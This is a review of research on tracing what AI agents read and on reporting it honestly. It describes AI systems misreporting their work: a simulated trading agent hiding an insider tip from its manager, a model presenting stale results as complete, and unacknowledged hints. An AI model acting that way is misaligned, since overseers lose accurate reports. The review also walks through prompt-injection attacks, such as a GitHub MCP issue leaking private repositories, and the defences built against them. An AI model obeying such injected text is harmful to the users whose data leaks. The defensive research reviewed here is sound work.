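Most errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were missing or incomplete citations for information the system had. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of internal notes instead of the source documents. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, tended to attach invented statistics to real sources.

The method partly explains the orchestrator's share. Because the search starts at the final report and stops at the first agent found at fault, a sentence that both the researcher and the orchestrator got wrong counts only against the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. The verdicts are also uncertain, since the automatic labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time on 50 sentences from AI-Q.

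Excerpts copied word for word from a single page were the most reliable material in AI-Q; 3.8% contained errors. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator these excerpts in place of the researchers' notes. Separately, they told it not to use uncited information. On a set of 50 questions, each change raised the share of supported sentences by about five points from 64.5%. The standard errors are three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

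Even a perfect version of this method would infer links between texts from whether one supports the other. If two pages in the input contain the same figure, the method cannot determine which one the agent took it from.

### Hints that change the answer

To catch a model using a source it does not name, an experimenter needs to know that the source had an effect. Hint experiments test for such an effect by asking a model the same question with and without a planted hint. If the answer changes to the hinted one, the hint probably influenced it, and the experimenter then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

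*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions for two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

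Young repeated the experiment with the same six kinds of hints on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers, so the low figures from 2025 do not hold for every model. But a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who receives just the final answer would usually not learn of the hint.

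These percentages depend heavily on who or what classifies the cases. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

An agent usually finds information through tools, whereas the older experiments put the hint in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The hints revealed a user's preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, before the model answered a question to which that preference might be relevant. Each hint was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The same text appeared in the user's message in one condition and in a tool result in the other.

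They define two rates over the answers in the test:

- F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference.
- V is the share of those preference-following answers for which the reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer.

The share of answers that follow the preference without any acknowledgment in the reasoning is F × (1 − V). If half of the answers follow the preference (F = 0.5) and 40% of those include an acknowledgment (V = 0.4), this share of all answers is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

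On all 15 models, V was lower when the hint came through a tool rather than a user message, and when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A system prompt that asked models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in unacknowledged answers on only seven models. On one of those, Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because the model acknowledged hints in the user's message less often.

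An answer can match the preference by coincidence, since each question has only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced such coincidences by excluding cases where the model had already taken a firm position without a hint. Some probably remain, and in those cases the model had no influence to disclose. If tool hints also influence the models less than user hints do, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matching answers for tool hints and exaggerate the gap between the two. The experimenters also wrote the tool call, so the models never chose to look anything up. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that agents will be more open about material they retrieve than about what a user tells them.

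### Sources and gaps that an agent leaves out

The hint experiments give the model no particular reason to hide the hint. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues set up a different situation, in which a simulated trading agent received an insider tip, traded on it, and then hid the tip when explaining the trade to its manager. The tip was among the messages the agent had received, so a log of those messages would have included it.

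Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested a less dramatic omission on GPT-5.6 Sol, using a scenario that Huang and colleagues devised earlier in 2026. The model receives the log of an agent that ran a narrow query and got its results, then sent a broader query whose results never arrived. The user asks a question that only the broader query can answer. An honest report would disclose that the data is missing, but the model can produce a plausible answer from the narrow query and present it as if it came from the broader one.

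Across 100 such logs, GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention the missing data in 73 cases, according to a model judge. Adding "Be honest in your response." to the request reduced this to 9 cases, but in 83 cases the model still answered from the old results and only added a caveat. When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any tool call had failed to return data, it said yes for all 110 logs in a preliminary check, so an inability to see the problem does not explain the omissions.

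Rocchia then asked for a structured record after the answer, with a section where the model had to list unresolved items or declare that there were none. In 70 of 100 cases (71 in an earlier run), the model declared that nothing was open while the query was still pending. The record also never revealed anything that the answer had concealed, since in all 30 cases where the record mentioned the gap, the answer mentioned it too.

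A form with a field for missing data is therefore not an independent check if the model fills it in along with its answer. The result covers one model at a low reasoning setting, and the logs were synthetic. Rocchia wrote the record format, but the finding does not favour it, and he published the test plan beforehand. A human check showed that the judge was unreliable at distinguishing reports that properly refused to answer from those that added a caveat. The human and the judge agreed much more often, in 46 of 48 cases, on whether an answer mentioned the gap at all.

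### How far a source's authority affects what an agent does

An agent may use a source it should not have relied on and still act correctly, and then neither its report nor the result reveals a problem. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that must email a contract to Alice. It has a trusted directory entry with her address and an old note with a different one. If the directory lookup fails, the old note may determine where the contract goes.

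Liao and colleagues audit 450 tasks in which an open-weight model must choose its next action. They add one statement to the context and label it as coming from either a trusted current record or an untrusted external note. In some tests the statement supports the correct action, and in others it proposes a competing one. The statement, its position and the rest of the prompt stay the same across the two versions, so any consistent difference in results must come from the label.

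Changing the label changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% with a supporting one. With a competing statement, the rate ranged from 0.8% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A model that ignored the labels and believed every statement would have a rate of zero, so this rate does not measure how often untrusted sources mislead agents. Changing the label from trusted to untrusted mostly improved the choices, with 4.0% going from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

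The error rates are more informative about untrusted influence. The models chose wrongly in 6.7% of cases before a competing statement was added, 9.5% when it was labelled untrusted, and 12.2% when it was labelled trusted. They gave the untrusted statement less weight but did not ignore it. These prompts included a written policy on which sources could determine an action. Without the policy, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement was 14.9%.

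Liao and colleagues also removed one piece of valid evidence at a time. In 2.4% of these comparisons, the model was right with the full context, wrong after the removal, and right again once they had also deleted the unauthorised material. In one case, a traveller had authorised two bags, an outdated preference was for four, and the model booked two. When the researchers removed the authorisation, it booked four. When they also removed the old preference, it booked two again. A report on the first run could have named the authorisation as the only source, and the booking would have given no reason to doubt it.

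The tasks deliberately mix good and bad evidence, so the rates do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The labels were only text in the prompt, so the audit shows how models respond to a sentence about where something came from. Models may respond differently to material that actually arrives through an untrusted tool.

### What self-reports are good for, and whether training improves them

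Self-reports are still useful. They require only a few extra tokens, whereas testing a source's influence requires running the model again. They can also contain information that no access log has, such as why the agent preferred one of two conflicting figures, or that it considered a page and rejected it as outdated. A reader with a 500-page transcript will often need such a note to know where to look. The report may be wrong, but the reader can check a specific claim about a specific source.

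Asking the model more questions is a weak remedy for errors. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own behaviour barely correlated with what they did (0.04), and the models understated how often they would behave harmfully. Models can also admit to things they have no tendency to do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked about several bad habits that none of the tested models had been trained into. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to inventing citations in 8 of 40 answers, and two Qwen models did so in one answer each. A model's admission that it made up a source is therefore no more conclusive than a denial.

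Training has produced more honest self-reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, the confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep its reward for the task and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

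On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure includes cases with no violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model broke an instruction in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, while the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account with evidence is easier to produce than a consistent false one.

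OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and reports no test of statements about data origin. The method should still cover some of these statements. If an instruction requires the agent to read every file, or to cite only pages it opened, the confession should include any breach. Developers could also train the model on reports of access, using the transcript's list of what the agent opened as reliable labels. Influence is harder to report accurately. OpenAI says most missed confessions occurred because the model was confused or had not realised it had made a mistake, and a model may also fail to notice that an old note affected its answer. Rocchia's structured record doesn't settle the question, because he requested it in the prompt and did not train the model to be honest in it.

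The later *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore cannot change how the model does its task, whereas training a model to confess can, because the confession and the answer come from the same parameters. However, the adapter still has no record of which sources affected the answer.

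Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, come closer to training models to report influence. They collected examples of unexpected behaviour by language models, edited the prompts, and measured what changed across 30 responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. This shows that the names influenced the answer, whatever reason the model might have given.

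They then used such results to train models to predict whether a proposed edit to their own conversation would change their behaviour. The trained models predicted this substantially better than before, including on planted hints, which the training had not covered. This is encouraging because earlier methods often failed to generalise. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general questions.

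The improvement is of limited use for tracing data origin. The model only answers yes or no about an edit that someone else proposes, so the questioner must already suspect a particular source. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which could bring up a source nobody had thought of, but the results were mixed.

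## How an agent's runtime labels data and carries the labels forward

The runtime can record what an agent read as a plain list of calls, or it can include labels that it checks before letting the agent act.

### Recording calls without labels

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records an agent's calls from inside the agent's own program. Programmers add a short marker, called a decorator, to the code of each tool, and it saves the tool's inputs and outputs whenever the tool runs. A wrapper around the connection to the language model saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings. The system stores these records in the W3C's provenance vocabulary, in which a model call *used* a prompt and *generated* a response. A further link connects each tool run to the model calls that informed it.

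Their test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model scores the possible control settings, and an agent asks GPT-4o to pick one. The choice feeds into the decision about the next layer, so one bad answer can spoil many layers. With the recorded links, an engineer can go back from a faulty layer to the prompt and scores behind the first wrong choice. (The live connection to the printer's sensors was still under development.)

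These are observed links, since the model does not write them, but they exist only where a programmer has added the decorator. Flowcept, the underlying recording software, also has a setting that turns capture off. According to its documentation, a decorated function then runs normally, but Flowcept records nothing. An empty record can therefore mean either that the agent read nothing or that its reads were not recorded.

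### How Fides labels a run

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system built to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. Fides gives every piece of data the confidentiality and integrity labels from the first section and combines them with the join, ⊕.

Fides has two parts. The planner decides what happens next, which can be a query to the model, a tool call or a final answer. The planning loop carries out that decision and keeps the labels up to date. In its basic form, a run goes like this:

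1. The developer's instructions and the user's request enter with the lowest label, public and trusted, unless someone configures a different one.
2. The loop sends the conversation to the model. The reply takes the join of the labels of every message in the conversation.
3. If the reply asks for a tool call, the call and each of its arguments take the reply's label. The loop checks these labels against a policy, and runs the tool only if they pass.
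4. The tool's result takes the join of three things: the label of the call, the labels of the arguments, and the labels of all stored data that the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written takes the same label.
5. The result joins the conversation, which raises the conversation's label if necessary, and the loop starts again from step 2.

Costa and colleagues give two example policies. The first lets the agent take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows data into a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. For the second policy, the confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dana may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a text that draws on both.

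Step 2 causes the most difficulty because a single web page changes the label of everything the model writes afterwards. The rule exists because a language model computes each word from its whole context, and the runtime cannot detect which parts made a difference. A page can change a reply even if none of its words appear in the reply. Costa and colleagues concede that the rule may be too conservative, and mention methods that try to find the messages that affected the output and rerun the model on those alone.

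### The label of the supplier report

In the supplier example, the agent reads the price list P, the contract C and the web page W, in that order, and then writes its report.

| Step | Label of the source itself | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | public, trusted | public, trusted |
| Read P | internal, trusted | internal, trusted |
| Read C | confidential, trusted | confidential, trusted |
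| Read W | public, untrusted | confidential, untrusted |

The report takes the label of the whole conversation:

(internal, trusted) ⊕ (confidential, trusted) ⊕ (public, untrusted) = (confidential, untrusted).

The report is confidential because of the contract and untrusted because of the web page. If the runtime had relied on the agent's own list of sources, which named only P and the audit file A, it would have wrongly labeled the report internal and trusted. Someone could then have passed the report to colleagues who are not allowed to see the contract.

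Fides treats a reply to the user as harmless, so it would deliver this report, along with its label, without a policy check. It would apply the policy if the agent tried to email the report or save it to a shared folder.

If the policy on channels were in force, though, the run might have stopped earlier, at the web fetch. Fetching a page sends an address to an outside server, and the model composed that address after reading the contract, so a manipulated model could put contract terms into it. The address has the label "confidential", so a company that treats web requests as a public channel would have to block the fetch. The agent could avoid this by reading W before both P and C, since the price list alone would make the address internal. That order works only if the company does not count opening a file as a consequential action. The report's label would be the same, because joins do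 not depend on order.

### Keeping data out of the planner's view

Once W is in the conversation, the agent can't take any more consequential actions, even ones unrelated to the page. To avoid this, Fides compares each tool result with the conversation's label before the model sees it. If part of the result has a stricter label, Fides stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other parts stay visible, so in a list of emails the model might see the dates but not the text.

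The model can use the variable's name as an argument in a later call, and Fides fills in the contents after the model has replied. Because the model composed the call without seeing the hidden text, the call remains trusted, while the argument keeps its own label. A policy for sending messages can then require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body.

Costa and colleagues go through three requests that need progressively more of the hidden data:

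- **Send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack.** The model never has to see the emails. It passes the variable on.
- **Summarise them first.** Another model, which cannot call tools, reads the variable and puts its summary into a new one. A hostile email can still manipulate this model, for example into writing an empty summary, but cannot change who receives the message.
- **Check whether one of them asks for a meeting and, if so, create the event.** Here the planner has to know something about the content before it can choose the next step. The isolated model may answer only yes or no, because the software restricts which words it can produce, and the planner reads that answer.

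In the third case, an attacker can still flip the answer but cannot fit instructions into it. Fides includes each value's type in its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this deliberate relaxation technically breaks the rule that only trusted data may determine a tool call.

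The supplier agent could use this to ask whether page W reports an insolvency. Hiding W from the planner protects the agent's other actions, but a report that includes a summary of the page is still untrusted, because the isolated model's summary gets the same label as the page.

Fides tracks only direct flows of data. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about a confidential file even if none of its contents leave the company. This is a form of Denning's implicit flow. Costa and colleagues don't track such flows because blocking them would in effect forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after using a tool that may read confidential data.

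### Results for Fides

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated environments. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks in separate runs, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
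|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The checks stop the attacks, and the variables recover some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. Averaged over the four environments, Fides with checks completed 50% of tasks and the basic planner with checks completed 42%, compared with 84% for an agent with no protection. Some of the drop from 84% is intended, since many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow whatever instructions it contains. Other failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names. With the reasoning model o1, Fides's lead over the basic planner grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, and current models would probably do better still.

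The zero in the last column depends on labels based on the benchmark's own attacks. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them, marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The hostile text therefore always had the right label. This shows that the checks work when the labels are correct, but a company would have to decide what to distrust before seeing the attacks. The tested version also hid data based only on its integrity, not its confidentiality, and did not include the restricted answers.

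Correct labels do not guarantee a sound decision. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides had hidden the transactions' subject lines because they were untrusted. The model looked at the amounts, judged a large one suspicious and changed the password without reading any subject lines, which were probably the evidence it needed most. The policy allowed this because every input to the decision was trusted.

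### Tracking values in a program

Fides can label data cautiously because it does not have to identify which passage the model used, whereas a system with finer labels has to track what went into each value.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by turning the task into a program before the agent reads anything untrusted. One model sees the user's request and writes the program. Another model, which cannot call tools, processes what the tools return. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the program's language as a restricted subset of Python. An interpreter, which is software that executes a program step by step, labels the inputs by their origin and checks the policy at each tool call. For the supplier report, the program might look roughly like this:

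```
prices = read_file("P")
terms  = read_file("C")
page   = fetch("W")
news   = extract(page, "recent news about the supplier")
report = write_report(prices, terms, news)
```

The interpreter can track each value through these lines. The report is again confidential and untrusted, because it draws on all three sources. But `prices` is still internal and trusted after the agent fetches W, as is anything the program computes from `prices` alone. In a basic Fides conversation, anything the model wrote at that point would already have the stricter label. The web page also cannot add a line to the program.

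The fixed program makes the record precise but the agent inflexible. If the user says "do whatever is due today on my to-do list", nobody can write out the tool calls before reading the list. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on seven agents from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, but allowed only 31.0% of harmless runs to finish. It also took 26.6 seconds per run, while their own system took about 4 to 5. They were testing a competitor, so these figures need some caution, although another group measured similar completion rates for CaMeL.

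*Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that using Python also makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, because Python programs can change the types of their values, jump elsewhere when an error occurs, and inspect themselves while running. It proposes using a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions instead.

### Different rules for different arguments

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a system based on the observation that the same web page can be a legitimate source for one argument of a tool call and a dangerous source for another. If a user asks an agent to email a summary of a page, the page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient.

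PACT gives each argument of each tool a role. A *target* is a destination such as a recipient or web address, and *content* is text such as a message body. The other roles are commands, credentials, selectors (which pick an object) and controls (which change how the tool behaves). Each value in the run has a set of sources *O* and a trust level *t*. When the agent combines two values, the sources accumulate and the lower trust level wins:

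merge(⟨*O*₁, *t*₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, *t*₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂)⟩.

The full rule also carries a list of checks the value must still pass. Before each call, PACT compares every argument's trust level with the minimum for its role and checks its sources against a list of forbidden ones. The body of the supplier report would have the sources {P, C, W} and the trust level of W. PACT could allow the agent to send it to an address the user supplied and refuse an address taken from W. If the company had forbidden C in external email, PACT would block the message.

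In the AgentDojo tests, PACT and CaMeL each reached 100% security on the three models that Fan and colleagues call the strongest, and PACT's task completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than CaMeL's.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL | PACT | Security, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% |
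| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |

The last column weakens the security result. Fan and colleagues used 27 attack tasks, and their percentages match counts out of 27, so the three "strongest" models resisted 24 to 26 of the attacks without any defence. That left PACT only one to three to stop. For the other two models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in the text and 100% in the table. Qwen-plus completed more tasks without a defence than any of the three "strongest" models, so its result should not be ignored. There is stronger evidence that PACT completes more tasks than CaMeL, since it did so on all five models.

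Fan and colleagues also describe Fides as judging a tool call only as a whole, but Costa and colleagues label each argument separately and use the same example of a trusted recipient with an untrusted body. In the PACT tests, Fides let some attacks through on every model, while Costa and colleagues stopped all attacks on the same benchmark, so the two versions of Fides or their policies probably differed. PACT mainly adds the standard set of roles and a way to assign them automatically from the tools' descriptions.

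PACT's remaining errors come from guessing roles and origins. On 20 real tools, its automatic procedure assigned the right role in 87.1% of cases and the right origin in 77.4%. To find a value's origin, PACT looks for matching text, applies rules for common transformations, and uses a language model to classify the rest, so it infers many origins rather than observing them. Wrong roles led PACT to block harmless calls, and wrong origins mostly affected runs in which web content ended up in an email. PACT made no errors in 17 constructed scenarios when it was given the true roles and origins, which suggests that the rule itself is sound.

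### Who supplies the list of sources

Sequeira and colleagues' Agent-Sentry records a provenance graph that connects each argument of each tool call to the earlier steps it came from. The model that drives the agent supplies these connections, so the graph is not an independent record. The system adds instructions to the agent's prompt and extra fields to every tool. For each argument, the model must fill in which sources it used and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The runtime removes these fields before it runs the tool.

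The links in the graph therefore come from the model's own reports, which Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge are "not always reliable". Their software checks some of these reports. If the model claims to have copied a value from a trusted source, the software checks that the value occurs there. It also searches the text of earlier untrusted results for each value, which can reveal that an account number came from an email when the model named the user's request as its source. If the model names a source that does not exist, the software treats the origin as unknown.

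These checks work well for copied values. But if the supplier agent takes a price from the web page, adds 10% for shipping and names the price list as the source, the result appears in neither document, so text matching cannot show where it came from. At most, the software can treat the value as unverified. The problem is more serious because Sequeira and colleagues allow for an attacker taking over the model during the run, and that model would also fill in the source fields. Their attacks came from existing benchmarks and were probably not written to make an agent misreport its sources.

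Agent-Sentry uses the graph to decide whether to allow a call. A classifier compares the graph's pattern with those of earlier runs, a list of known argument values settles some of the unclear cases, and a language model judges the rest. When tested on the same recorded runs the researchers had fitted it to, the system allowed 95.1% of harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks. When they held back part of the runs for testing, the figures were 87.1% and 93.2%. Self-reported sources can evidently help catch attacks, but the graph is unsuitable for checking the agent's account, because a false account would produce a false graph.

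The Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which Chinaei (2026) presents in *Causality Laundering*, keeps its graph outside the agent. It runs as a separate process between the agent and its tools, and the agent can change neither the graph nor the rules. ARM has five trust levels, from system instructions at the top through user input, trusted tool output and untrusted tool output to the descriptions that come with tools. A call gets the lowest trust level of any data in its history:

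MinTrust(*call*) = min { trust(*d*) : *d* is an ancestor of the call }.

By default, ARM denies any call whose trust level is below "trusted tool output". In one scenario, an agent reads a hostile email, passes the text through a formatting tool, and tries to send the result to the finance department. A check of the immediate source would find only the harmless formatting tool, but ARM traces the text back to the email and denies the call. In a controlled test by Fan and colleagues, removing the history of earlier steps from PACT lowered its security from 100% to 80%.

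For the supplier report, ARM would find W among the ancestors and assign the trust level of untrusted tool output. This matches the integrity half of the Fides label, because taking the lowest trust level is the same operation as the integrity join. The rule also has the same drawback, since one untrusted ancestor lowers the trust level of everything that follows and nothing raises it again. Chinaei leaves how to restore trust safely to future work.

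ARM's algorithm starts from a list of the data that went into a call, so it depends on that list being accurate. ARM would have the same weakness as Agent-Sentry if the model supplied the list, and would be close to basic Fides if the runtime listed everything in the model's context. Chinaei tested ARM on three scenarios he constructed to show its advantages over a simpler check, but not on any benchmark.

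### Labelling tools at a gateway

All these systems need someone to label individual pieces of data. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) avoids most of that work by labelling tools instead. Its system, SAMOS, is for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. All MCP calls pass through a gateway, a program between the agent and the tool servers. For each tool, the developer or administrator manually marks the sources it reads from and the destinations it writes to as high or low confidentiality. The gateway keeps one label for the whole session and updates it after each call.

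The evidence is a case study of a real weakness in GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the open issues in a public code repository, where an attacker has posted an issue asking for information about the repository author's other projects. The agent reads the author's private repositories and publishes what it finds in the public one. SAMOS prevents this by stopping the agent when it tries to open a private repository after reading the public issue.

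This rule is stricter than Denning's, which would let the agent read the private repository but then stop it from writing to the public one. The stricter rule in effect treats public data as untrusted. It would stop the supplier agent from opening the contract after reading the web page, even if the report never left the company.

Labelling by tool is also too coarse when one tool reads several kinds of data. The supplier agent may use the same file reader for the price list and the contract. If the administrator marks that reader as high, the price list is treated as confidential too, but if the administrator marks it as low, the contract loses its protection. Ntousakis suggests that such a tool could either return a label with each result or become two tools, one for public data and one for private. The first option brings back labels on data, and the second relies on the agent to pick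 the right tool.

A gateway has the practical advantage of requiring no changes to the agent, but it covers only the connections that go through it. The user has to list the gateway in the agent's configuration in place of the tool servers. If someone lists a server there directly, the gateway doesn't record that connection or apply the policy to it.

### What the runtime cannot label

A label can be wrong from the start. By default, Fides treats the user's message as public and trusted. If an employee pastes a paragraph of the contract into the request, the runtime labels it as public, and it labels text pasted from a website as trusted. Facts the model learned in training get no label of their own, because no tool call brings them in.

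Some tools return data with no label. The tests of Fides relied on wrappers, small pieces of code around each tool that label its results. Someone has to write these wrappers and keep them correct. PACT gives external sources the lowest trust level by default and applies the more conservative label in doubtful cases. This is safer than assuming unlabelled data is harmless, but it blocks more legitimate work.

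Labels can also disappear between runs. In the formal model of Fides, a file that the agent writes takes the label of the call that wrote it. An ordinary folder doesn't store that label. If the agent saves the supplier report in a folder that the next agent's wrapper treats as internal and trusted, the contract terms and web content in the report will be treated the same way.

The largest gap in tracking occurs when an agent runs a command or a script. Fides computes a result's label from all the stored data that a tool may have read. That set is small and known for a tool that looks up one record, but for a command line it can include every file the agent's account can open. If the runtime assumes that the command read all of them, it will label nearly everything the agent produces as confidential and untrusted. If it labels only the text of the command and the printed output, it misses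 whatever the script opened while running.

If the supplier agent had run a script, `build_report.py`, that opened the contract and printed one total, the transcript would contain the command and the total but no entry for C. The runtime would therefore label the report without accounting for the contract. Detecting that the script opened the file requires recording file access in the operating system, which every program must go through to read from the disk.

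## How the operating system records files and processes an agent's log misses

If the supplier agent runs a script, `analysis.py`, that loads ten spreadsheets and prints one average, the transcript contains only "ran analysis.py" and the average. To read each spreadsheet, the script, like any program, has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, which then copies the file's contents into the script's memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, the network and the starting of processes (running programs).

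If the agent wrote the script during the run, the transcript contains its text, but a reader cannot always tell from the text which files the script opened. A script can load everything in a folder or choose files based on the contents of another file. The research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) compares its working folder before and after a step, which reveals changed files but does not detect files that a script only read.

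### How eBPF records system calls

The developers of PASS, the Harvard system from the first section, had to build their own version of Linux to record what programs read. Newer monitors can use eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which runs small programs inside an unmodified Linux kernel. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, explain the mechanism, which works roughly like this:

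1. Someone with administrator rights attaches a small program to a hook, which is a point in the kernel such as the end of a file read.
2. Before loading the program, the kernel's verifier analyses it. It rejects any program that it cannot show will finish, stay within the memory it may use, and call the kernel's functions correctly.
3. Whenever the event occurs, the kernel runs the program. The program can store information between events in tables called maps.
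4. The program puts records into a buffer, and ordinary software outside the kernel collects them and assembles the history.

Because the hook runs when the event happens, the monitor doesn't have to check at the right moment. The alternative is to take snapshots at intervals. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) presents a portable recorder for Windows, macOS and Linux that works this way. In the paper's tests, a process lasting about 16 milliseconds was detected in 18 of 30 runs when the recorder took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it took one every 500 milliseconds. The recorder also increased the running time of three test workloads by 62% to 409%.

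### Agent-Warden's four rules

Agent-Warden gives every process and every regular file a marker, which is a single bit. The marker is 1 if the agent may have influenced that process or file. At the start, only the agent's own process has it. Four rules then spread it:

1. A new process inherits the marker of the process that started it, and keeps it if it switches to running a different program.
2. When a marked process writes to a file, the file becomes marked.
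3. When an unmarked process reads from a marked file, the process becomes marked.
4. When a marked process ends, the process that started it becomes marked.

All four perform the same calculation. Write *m*(*u*) for the marker of *u*. If an event may carry influence from *u* to *v*, then

*m*(*v*) ← *m*(*v*) ∨ *m*(*u*),

where ∨ means "or". This is Denning's join for the smallest useful lattice, which has only two classes. As with her labels, combining never removes a marker.

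Agent-Warden waits until a system call returns and checks that the file operation succeeded before applying a rule to it. A read or write must have transferred more than zero bytes. Without this check, a program that tried to open a file that does not exist, or that it lacks permission to open, would be linked to a file it never obtained.

The fourth rule deliberately records too many links. A short-lived helper may pass its result to its parent in a way the file rules do not track, so Agent-Warden links the two even without evidence that this happened. The link is false if the parent ignored the helper.

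Suppose the supplier agent runs `build_report.py`, the script from the previous section, which reads contract C and this time also saves a file. That night, a mailing program that the agent did not start reads the file and prepares a digest.

| Event | Rule | Marked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The run begins | – | agent |
| The agent starts the script | 1 | agent, script |
| The script reads contract C | none | agent, script |
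| The script writes `totals.csv` | 2 | agent, script, `totals.csv` |
| The script ends | 4 (agent already marked) | agent, `totals.csv` |
| The mailing program reads `totals.csv` | 3 | agent, `totals.csv`, mailing program |
| The mailing program writes `digest.txt` | 2 | agent, `totals.csv`, mailing program, `digest.txt` |

The agent's session may have ended hours before the mailing program ran, but the file still connects them. Agent-Warden attaches the marker to the inode, the kernel's internal record of a file, so the marker also survives renaming. This partly solves the problem that a Fides label disappears when an agent saves its report in an ordinary folder, but the markers are kept only in memory and are lost on restart.

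Nothing changes in the third row because the contract has no marker to pass on. The marker identifies what the agent may have influenced, but someone checking the digest wants to know what influenced the digest. They would have to follow the recorded events backwards from `digest.txt` to `totals.csv`, then to the script, and then to C.

Another option is to give each source its own marker. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this in the kernel to enforce rules on coding agents. It detected 77.2% of rule violations, compared with 34% to 40% for methods that check only prompts or tool calls, including Fides. By design, two-thirds of the violations in that test happened inside programs the agent had started, so the gap would be smaller on simpler work.

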